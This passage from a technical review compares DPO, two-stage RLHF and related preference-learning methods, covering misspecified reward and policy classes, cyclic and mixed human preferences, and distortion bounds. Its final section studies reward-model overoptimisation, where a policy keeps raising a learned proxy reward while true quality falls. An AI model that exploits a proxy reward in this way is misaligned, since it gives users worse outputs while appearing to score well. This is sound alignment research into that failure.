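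For a language model, AuxDPO gives each stored response one offset and replaces the constraint with a penalty for violating it. A large model can have billions of weights, while its training data has only some hundred thousand stored responses. If the gradients of those responses are linearly independent, only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Any benefit would then depend on how loosely the penalty enforces the constraint, and the theorem doesn't cover loose enforcement.

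The reported gains are still large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on either UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or part of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. For MMLU-Pro, they paired the correct answer, as the preferred response, with a wrong one. The table gives the share of MMLU-Pro questions each model answered correctly. The starting model scored 25.4%.

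| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

DPOP is a variant of DPO that discourages lowering the probability of preferred responses. In a second set of tests, Gopalan and colleagues measured how often a model gave the better of two responses the higher score. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and both kinds of training data. IPO beat AuxDPO when Llama-3.2-1B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro.

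The most direct test of the mechanism restricted how much of the network could be trained. AuxDPO had a significant advantage over DPO when only the last block or a small adapter was trainable, which is where misspecification should be worst. But these experiments include no two-stage RLHF model, so we don't know whether AuxDPO moves towards the policy that two-stage RLHF would find. The advantage could also arise because the offsets absorb incorrect preference labels.

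### Which of the two classes is too small

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods for every combination of adequate and inadequate classes. One of their constructions uses the same one-parameter policy, with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, $\beta = 1$, and $\theta$ restricted to the range −2 to 2. All pairs are equally common. Their restricted reward class requires the third response's score to be the average of the other two. The table gives the exact value of the true KL-penalised objective in each case, compared with 8.0 for the reference policy.

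| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class too small |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy allowed | Both methods: 11.6 | Two-stage RLHF: 8.0; DPO: 11.6 |
| Policy class too small | Two-stage RLHF: 9.9; DPO: 8.0 | Both methods: 8.0 |

When only the policy class is too small, DPO stays at the reference policy. People are evenly split between the first two responses, which fits $\theta = 0$. They almost always prefer either one to the third, but a change in $\theta$ that improves the fit for one of these comparisons worsens it for the other. Two-stage RLHF instead maximises reward, which moves $\theta$ to 2 or −2. This arbitrarily favours one of two equally good responses but cuts the probability of the bad third response from 33% to 12%.

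This gap appears only when the good responses' reward exceeds that of the others by more than about $3\beta$. With a stronger penalty, two-stage RLHF also stays at the reference. The example from Gopalan and colleagues has no such threshold, so a strong penalty doesn't in general make the two methods safe to interchange.

DPO does better than two-stage RLHF when the reward class is too small but the policy can be any distribution. The conflict that limited DPO before now limits the reward model, whose best fit gives all three responses the same score. The second stage therefore stays at the reference policy. DPO doesn't need a reward model and recovers the ideal tilted policy.

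If the reward and policy classes are both too small but can express exactly the same rewards, DPO and two-stage RLHF return the same policy. Online DPO, which gathers comparisons from the current policy during training, can then do better than either. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, ordinary DPO scores 15.6 and online DPO scores 20.3, because the new comparisons change the weights in the projection in a way that helps in this example. In the case where only the policy class is too small, online DPO stays at the reference policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its objective approximate the true one.

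If the reward and policy classes are both too small but one is larger than the other, either DPO or two-stage RLHF can do better. In one example, the only available reward model wrongly ranks one of two equally good responses far above the other. Two-stage RLHF still scores 0.73 against DPO's 0.67, because the mistake happens to make the bad response rarer. In another, a larger reward class leads two-stage RLHF to exaggerate the rewards and overshoot the best policy, but the loss is less than 0.00001. These examples show that neither method is always better, but they give little idea of how large the differences are in practice.

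Shi and colleagues also tested the four cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from a safety dataset and an existing reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy and worse with the weak reward model. It also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. For the runs with a strong reward model, they gave two-stage RLHF the true reward, so those runs don't test whether it would keep its advantage with a reward model trained on comparisons.

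It is hard to say which case describes a real system. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy needs more capacity than a reward model because it has to generate a response token by token, while the reward model only has to judge the finished text. But developers may also use much smaller reward models. Shi and colleagues cite a 175-billion-parameter policy trained with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

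### A simple reward can need a complicated policy

The difference between judging and generating also affects how many comparisons each method needs when both classes are adequate. In the two-token task from the background section, the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can learn that directly. A policy has to choose the first token $a$ before it knows the second token $b$, so its score for $a$ must also include the value of what may follow,

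$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\big[e^{r(a,b)/\beta}\big],$$

where $r(a,b)$ is the second token's contribution to the reward. This term depends on the reference policy and can involve all $d$ features, even when the first token's reward involves very few.

This is why the sparse reward model's error is of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least $d/n$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, DPO needs about 109 times as many comparisons as the sparse reward model to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

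This advantage is much less secure than the factor suggests. The lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ is of order $d^2$, which is about 100 million comparisons here. To achieve the $k\log d/n$ rate, the reward model's estimator has to find the best set of 10 features among roughly $10^{33}$ sets. For a practical estimator, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, Shi and colleagues prove only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. At 100 million comparisons that bound is about 0.001, ten times worse than the 0.0001 that DPO achieves. The practical estimator may do better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO in the range where the lower bound for DPO holds.

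The factor also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which 4.2–7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. With 10,000 features, $k$ is then between 420 and 750, and the factor falls from 109 to between 2.6 and 1.4.

A better reward estimate matters only if it leads to a better policy, and the proven separation is even narrower for policies than for reward estimates. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the upper bound on two-stage RLHF's shortfall in the true objective is below the lower bound for DPO only between about 100 million and 11 billion comparisons. This calculation again ignores constants and assumes the intractable estimator.

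Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either with DPO or as an ordinary reward model. As the dataset shrank, the reward model outperformed the reward implied by DPO at judging both which response was better and which was safer. This supports the view that DPO needs more data, but it isn't evidence that sparsity is the reason, because the reward model used no sparse estimator.

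### Bounds that favour each method at different sample sizes

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison, measures the true reward without subtracting the KL penalty. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of $d$ features and policies are log-linear. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, when the reward class contains the true reward, sampling noise adds a term of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ to the bound for two-stage RLHF and one of order $d/(\beta n)$ to the bound for DPO. Both methods also lose some reward because the KL penalty keeps even the ideal policy from maximising reward alone.

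Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at $n = d/\beta^2$, which is a million comparisons for $d = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Two-stage RLHF has the better guarantee below this number, and DPO has the better one above it. This is consistent with the result of Shi and colleagues, where the reward model's advantage comes from exploiting sparsity.

When the reward class is too small, each bound has an extra term that more data cannot remove. For two-stage RLHF, this term is the distance between the true reward and the best reward in the class. For DPO, it reflects the distance between the best KL-penalised policy in the class and the ideal tilted policy. With plentiful data, which method has the better guarantee therefore depends on whether the reward or the policy is harder to approximate.

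### Does the reference policy have to agree with people?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence needs a further condition even in the ideal case. They argue that the methods optimise equivalent objectives only if every recorded pair satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

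The ideal tilted policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. This condition fails if the reference policy strongly favours the less preferred response.

The standard derivation of DPO doesn't need this condition. Its steps are valid whenever the reference policy gives both responses a positive probability, whichever is more likely.

A prompt with two responses shows the same thing. Suppose the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 10%, that response's reward is 1 point higher, and $\beta = 1$. The reference log-odds are −2.2, so the condition fails. The ideal tilted policy gives the better response a probability of 23%, so it still favours the worse one. The same policy minimises the population DPO loss, because its log-odds are exactly 1 above the reference's, which makes the implied preference probability match the true 73%.

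The condition identifies when the optimum that the methods share ranks a pair of responses as people do. This is useful because a developer might assume that a fully trained policy favours the preferred response in every pair. But Yang and colleagues themselves describe a wrong ranking by two-stage RLHF as the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, and with unlimited data DPO makes the same trade-off.

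They also argue that DPO can keep the wrong ranking because its gradient weakens as training proceeds. But in the example the optimum is at 23%, so training would have to go past the optimum to reach a tie. DPO fits infinite log-odds to a single verdict, and these move its optimum away from the ideal tilted policy, but they arise whether or not the reference policy meets the condition.

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss to push the preferred response ahead in absolute terms. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, another instruction-following benchmark, its win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The margin may well be worthwhile when the reference policy is poor, but it changes the objective, so the ideal tilted policy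 is no longer CPO's target.

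## Preferences that no single score can represent

In the last section, people's preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, so a large enough network would have removed the errors. But no set of scores can reproduce a cycle of preferences, however large the network, as the background section explained. Suppose people prefer response $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, each with probability 0.7. To match these probabilities, each response would need a score 0.85 above the next one in the cycle.

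### How the choice of pairs decides the winner

If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is about 0.08 nats per comparison above the lowest possible value (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). More data doesn't reduce this excess.

If annotators compare $a$ and $b$ far more often than the other pairs, the fit gets that pair almost right and scores $a$ 0.85 above $b$. Response $c$ beats $a$ as often as it loses to $b$, so its score is halfway between theirs and the ranking is $a$, $c$, $b$. If annotators mostly compare $b$ and $c$, the ranking is $b$, $a$, $c$. Even a small imbalance in how often pairs are compared can change the policy substantially, because optimisation magnifies small differences in score. The table gives the ideal tilted policy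 for the fitted scores, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response probability one third.

| Comparisons collected | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each pair | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Twice as many of a and b | 81% | 3% | 16% |
| Twice as many of b and c | 16% | 81% | 3% |
| Twice as many of c and a | 3% | 16% | 81% |

People's preferences are the same in every row, so the data-collection plan determines which response wins. Whichever one wins, 70% of people would have preferred one of the other two.

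Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general rule that the table illustrates. Fitting a score gives more weight to pairs that annotators compared more often. DPO does the same when its policy class is too small, but when no single score can represent the preferences, the fit has to compromise between pairs even if the score can be any function.

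Pukdee and colleagues also describe which datasets a score can fit. If a developer draws each winning response from a distribution $p_+$ and each losing response independently from another distribution $p_-$, the data fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with score $\log(p_+/p_-)$. Data collected this way can also reproduce any Bradley-Terry preferences. They note that developers can meet this condition by using separate "good" and "bad" generators. This removes the structural error, but the score then measures how much more often the good generator writes a response than the bad one. It reflects human preferences only as far as the choice of generators does.

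### Measuring the inconsistency

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from any Bradley-Terry model. Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the true log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. For three responses to the same prompt, they add the log-odds around the triangle:

$$\mathrm{curl}(y_1,y_2,y_3)=f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1).$$

If the log-odds are differences of scores, their sum around a cycle of three responses is zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The triangle-curl $\mathcal I$ is the average square of this sum over triples of responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

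In the example the sum is 2.54. If the three responses are equally common, three draws are all different 2/9 of the time. The sum is zero otherwise, so $\mathcal I \approx 1.44$.

Triangle-curl can be positive without a cycle. If $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $a$ beats $c$, each 70% of the time, the majority has a consistent ranking. But given the first two rates, Bradley-Terry would require $a$ to beat $c$ 84% of the time. The sum is 0.85, a third of its value in the cycle, and $\mathcal I$ is a ninth of its value there.

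Wills and colleagues then bound the lowest excess loss that any score in a given class can reach. Write $\Delta_s$ for the difference in score $s$ between two responses, and let $s^*$ be each response's average log-odds of beating a randomly drawn one. Then

$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal I\;\le\;\inf_s L(\Delta_s)-L^*\;\le\;\frac18\inf_s\mathbb E\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta_{s^*})^2\big]+\frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal I.$$

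The term with $s^*$ measures limited capacity, and a larger network can shrink it. The lower bound also requires all true and predicted probabilities to lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

For the cycle, the bounds are about 0.022 and 0.060, and the true value is 0.055. The true value is below 0.08 because a third of independent draws pair a response with itself, and those pairs add nothing. The bounds are much less informative for lopsided preferences. If some preferences reach 99%, $\delta$ is at most 0.01, and the upper bound is at least 2,500 times the lower one even with unlimited capacity. In that case, the theorem proves that a floor exists but gives only a very wide range for its value.

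Developers cannot yet use triangle-curl as a routine check on their data, because Wills and colleagues leave constructing an estimator to future work. This is likely to be difficult for datasets with one verdict per pair, since triangle-curl is defined using the win rates of all three pairs in a triangle.

### One bound for four kinds of error

The same paper combines this structural error with the other three sources. For a DPO policy trained on $n$ comparisons, with scores clipped to the range $-B$ to $B$, the excess loss is, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, at most

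$$\underbrace{C\,(DW)^{-4h/d}}_{\text{capacity}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathcal I}{24}}_{\text{structure}}+\underbrace{8\,\mathfrak R_n+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Here $D$ and $W$ set the network's depth and width, $d$ is the number of inputs that describe a prompt and response, and $h \le 1$ measures the smoothness of $s^*$. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well the class can fit random labels, and $M=\log(1+e^{2B})$. The last term, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, is the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest attainable.

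For the cycle, with scores of at most 3 and a probability of 95%, the second sampling term is about 0.16 with 10,000 comparisons and falls below the structural term of 0.06 at about 74,000. Beyond that, more data can tighten the guarantee by less than 0.06 unless $\mathfrak R_n$ is still large, which it may well be because it can grow with the size of the network.

The capacity term goes to zero as the network grows, but perhaps very slowly. With 1,000 inputs and $h = 1$, doubling both depth and width lowers it by only about 0.6%. A real network may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that any network of practical size has reached the structural floor.

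The bound carries over to contextual preference accuracy, the measure from the background section, but it can guarantee less accuracy than random guessing achieves. In the cycle with equal counts, an excess loss of 0.08 gives a bound that allows accuracy to fall 41 percentage points below the best possible 70%, while random guessing falls only 20 points below it.

Even good accuracy doesn't show that people will like the policy's outputs. Suppose 80% of comparisons are between $a$ and $b$, and each of the other two pairs accounts for 10%. The fitted ranking is $a$, $c$, $b$, which matches the majority preference between $a$ and $b$ but reverses it for the other two pairs. Accuracy is 62% on pairs distributed as in the data, but only 43% if the three pairs count equally. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference, the ideal tilted policy outputs $a$ about 97% of the time, although 70% of people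 prefer $c$ to $a$.

### Finer distinctions expose more cycles

A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called a learned representation, which a final layer turns into a score. Two responses with the same representation therefore get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from merging responses that people distinguish. The agreement cost arises because no score fits the win rates that remain after merging.

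Their example is a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. If a coarse representation merges two of them, the averaged win rates are 50% for every pair. Equal scores fit these rates perfectly, so the whole excess loss of 0.038 is embedding loss. A representation that separates all three responses has no embedding loss, but no score can fit the cycle, so the agreement cost is 0.038 and the total excess loss is unchanged.

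Dong and colleagues conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal. In their tests on synthetic preferences and existing data, including joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. The population loss alone can't explain this. If a larger representation keeps every distinction that a smaller one makes, it also allows every score that the smaller one allows, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. Their lower bound also limits the differences between scores, in a way that varies with the representation. The intermediate optimum probably comes from a limit of this kind or from imperfect fitting. A more familiar reason to avoid the largest representation is that it has more parameters to estimate from finite data.

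### Raters who are each consistent

A group of people can have cyclic preferences even if each person's choices follow Bradley-Terry. Suppose one third of raters give $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of 8, 4 and 0, another third give them 0, 8 and 4, and the rest give them 4, 0 and 8. In the pooled data, $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each about 65% of the time.

Mixing Bradley-Terry raters cannot produce the 70% cycle, though. For any one such rater, the three probabilities around the cycle sum to less than 2, so their averages across raters do too, but in the 70% cycle they sum to $3 \times 0.7 = 2.1$. That cycle can arise only if some individuals' own choices are inconsistent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of such inconsistency going back to 1954.

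In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) explain that when DPO learns from a mixed population, with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, its implied rewards rank responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a response drawn from the dataset's distribution. This can differ from the average reward across raters, because a strong preference adds little more to the count than a moderate one.

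Their summary example has three groups of equal size. The first gives long, medium and short summaries scores of 4, 1 and 0, the second gives them 0, 1 and 4, and the third 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, while medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win slightly more than half of their comparisons with either alternative, so DPO ranks them first.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In another example, two equally large groups score three responses (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second response has the highest average. DPO ranks it highest if the third response makes up 2% of the dataset, but ranks the first response highest if the third makes up 4%.

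To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the answer options as responses. Changing the sampling distribution could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The surveys didn't ask people to compare pairs of answers, so these rankings come from a fitted model of choice. The results suggest that the problem occurs outside invented examples, but they don't show how often it occurs in language-model data.

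### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses how bad the result can be for users on average. Each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma(u(y)-u(y')))$. The steepness $\gamma$ sets how reliably users choose the response they value more. At $\gamma = 5$, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility available to the average utility its policy delivers.

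With one comparison per user and no KL limit, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $\gamma = 5$. In the worst case, then, even the best method delivers only about 39% of the achievable utility. This holds with unlimited users, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about how strongly each person feels.

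The table gives their bounds for large $\gamma$. In the last column, the policy has to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, and the benchmark is the best policy within the same limit.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF and DPO | At least about $\gamma$, at most of order $\gamma^2$ | At least exponential in $\gamma$, or unbounded |
| Nash learning | About $\gamma/2$ | About $\gamma/2$ |

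The unbounded case arises when the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently of each other.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy with the highest worst-case win rate against opposing policies within the same KL limit, without fitting a score. In the 70% cycle with a uniform reference, this policy gives each response probability one third. Collecting extra comparisons of $a$ and $b$ wouldn't change the answer, because the method uses each pair's win rate, not the number of comparisons.

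These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that DPO usually loses this much. Gölz and colleagues also allow the policy to be any distribution within the KL limit and analyse one prompt at a time. They give finite-sample convergence bounds that depend on the number of comparisons, but these don't cover a network that has to generalise across prompts.

### A label from every type of user

Developers might instead aim directly for the policy that maximises the average reward across user types (groups that share a reward function), minus the usual KL penalty. Shirali and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons cannot identify this policy. Suppose 70% of users favour $a$ over $b$ by 1 point and 30% favour $b$ by 5 points. Then $a$ wins about 51% of comparisons, but $b$ has the higher average reward, by 0.8. If every user instead favoured $a$ by 0.055 points, the comparisons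 would look the same.

The problem becomes solvable if one representative of every user type labels every pair. With $m$ equally common types, each following Bradley-Terry, let $\Delta_u$ be type $u$'s reward for $y$ minus its reward for $y'$. The odds that all $m$ prefer $y$, against all preferring $y'$, are

$$\prod_{u}\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{m\bar\Delta},$$

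where $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward difference. The unanimous verdicts therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model of the average reward, multiplied by $m$. A developer can keep only these verdicts and train on them with the DPO loss, with the difference in implied rewards multiplied by $m$. With enough data this finds the right policy.

The drawback is that training ignores every pair on which the types disagree. Suppose there are four types, and on some kind of question two of them prefer $y$ with probability 90% and the other two prefer $y'$ with probability 90%. All four agree on only 1.6% of such pairs. To get 1,000 usable pairs, a developer would need to collect about 62,000 pairs and 247,000 labels.

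Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three annotator types, a direct loss must discard every sample with disagreement to be consistent. The proof covers any loss that depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give them. Developers can instead train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores and relabel the comparisons with the average. This uses all the labels and is consistent if each reward model is, but it requires several models and knowledge of each annotator's type.

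A less demanding alternative adds a correction to DPO for disagreement between users, and needs only pairs of preference judgements known to come from the same person. It brought the policy closer to the ideal one in a small synthetic test, but it relies on an approximation and is not statistically consistent.

They also trained Llama-3-8B on dialogue data relabelled by three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% under ordinary DPO to 71.7% with the unanimous-verdict loss. For reward models it rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But to build the dataset, they kept drawing new verdicts for each pair until the three types agreed, so every pair was usable and the experiment doesn't measure the data loss the theorem predicts.

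### Less noise around the same target

Ye and colleagues accept that the score model is wrong and try to reduce the sampling noise in what it learns. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains an auxiliary preference model, which can represent cycles because it doesn't have to use scores. It then uses the auxiliary model's predicted verdicts to adjust the main model's loss, subtracting the loss they would give on the collected pairs and adding the loss they would give on fresh pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy also produced the collected pairs, the two adjustments cancel on average, so the population minimiser stays the same.

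The 70% cycle illustrates the benefit. Suppose the dataset draws its pairs uniformly at random. By chance, it may contain more comparisons of $a$ and $b$ than of the other pairs, which pushes the scores towards $a$. A perfect auxiliary model corrects for this imbalance, although the noise in the verdicts remains. The correction reduces the variance of the fitted scores by 16%, about as much as collecting 19% more comparisons would. If the score model were correct, the imbalance wouldn't shift the scores, so correcting for it wouldn't help. Ye and colleagues prove that, in general, the leading-order reduction in variance is zero when the score model is correct.

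In the analysis of VRPO, the expected shortfall in true reward also contains a term for misspecification that VRPO does not change. The method therefore helps a developer reach the best-fitting score with less data, but that score may still lead to a poor policy.

The reported gains are large. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a GPT judge preferred VRPO's responses to DPO's in 78–81% of cases, depending on the sampling temperature. VRPO beat its closest competitor, Dr. DPO, a DPO variant designed for noisy labels, in 53–64% of cases. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rates against the supervised model from which training started were 93.8% for VRPO, 90.9% for Dr. DPO and 84.1% for DPO. The gains were smaller on a summarisation task where the comparisons came from a policy other than the reference policy.

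It is not clear how much of this improvement comes from lower variance. The theory averages over all possible fresh pairs, whereas the implementation approximates this average by sampling one pair for each prompt. If that pair stayed fixed throughout training, the noise it added would cancel the whole 16% saving in the cycle. The auxiliary model is also more flexible than the main one, and its predictions may help smooth out mislabelled comparisons. Ye and colleagues chose the dialogue data as a case of misspecified preferences because earlier work had found signs of flipped labels in it, so the results aren't direct evidence that VRPO helps with cycles.

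## Optimising against a reward model learned from limited data

When a policy is optimised against a learned reward, true quality often improves at first and then stalls or falls, while the learned reward keeps rising. This effect is called overoptimisation. Some of it is expected, because the highest-scoring responses are often ones the reward model overrates, but a developer with a given number of comparisons can't work out from this how far to optimise. Finding out requires measuring true quality at many points during optimisation, which is very expensive if people have to judge the responses.

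### A model in place of the annotators

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human annotators by using a large "gold" reward model instead. They treated its score as the truth, used it to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from the reference policy.

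The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies between 3 million and 3 billion, and the main policy 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which served as a test set. Each label favoured the response with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no noise.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-10, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With best-of-100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With best-of-30,000, it picked a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

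### Two curves

Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the reference. Setting the reference policy's score to zero, they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. This curve can't be right very close to the reference, because its slope becomes infinite there.

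The best-of-N formula passed a real test of prediction. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $N=1{,}000$, where the KL is 5.9 nats, and it then predicted the gold score up to $N=60{,}000$, or 10 nats. (For best-of-N, the KL is approximately $\log N-(N-1)/N$.)

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe KL for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

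Policies optimised against larger proxies reached higher gold scores and overoptimised less. The coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, except for $a$ under reinforcement learning, where a single value fitted proxies of every size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't raise the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. The coefficients showed no clear pattern as the dataset grew.

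Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty. When they added one, it raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but left the gold score unchanged. The penalty made training settle closer to the reference, much as stopping early would have done. They warn that these results could be sensitive to training settings. If they hold more widely, a penalty can stop a policy before it passes the peak gold score but doesn't raise that peak.

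### The same hump without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarisation data, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss. For each they tried seven values of $\beta$. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset, rather than using a gold reward.

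Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a weak penalty, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

The reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as their curve, so the evidence supports the claim that win rate rises and then falls, but doesn't establish a particular formula. DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences showed little or no relation to its win rate, so a developer couldn't have found the peak by tracking that accuracy.

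Rafailov and colleagues point to the DPO loss itself as a cause. Many policies can minimise it, and some give nearly all their probability to a response that appears in no comparison, as in the three-response example behind RPO.

### A ceiling set by data and distance

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give the missing rule for data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They assume a fixed collection of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (not the logistic function here). Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy is also independent of the rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$.

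A trained policy may use the comparisons in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the reference is at most $K$. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gold reward exceeds $\mu$ by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum. The first uses a standard inequality, which holds for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$ for which the terms are finite:

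$$\mathbb E_P[f]\le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb E_Q[e^f].$$

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the response distributions of the trained and reference policies, and let $K=\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives $\mathbb{E}_P[f]\le K+\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Take $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Under $Q$, $R$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ shows that the gain in expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_P[R]-\mu$, is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

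For the second half, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are possible answers to the prompt. The data reveal nothing about other responses, so choosing one of those earns $\mu$ on average. The policy therefore can't beat an all-knowing chooser who takes the best compared answer, or settles for $\mu$ if all of them are worse. Let $Z$ be this chooser's gain. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the compared answers, which gives

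$$\mathbb E[e^{tZ}]\le 1+2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Since the exponential is convex, $t\,\mathbb E[Z]\le\log(1+2pM)+t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ as before gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

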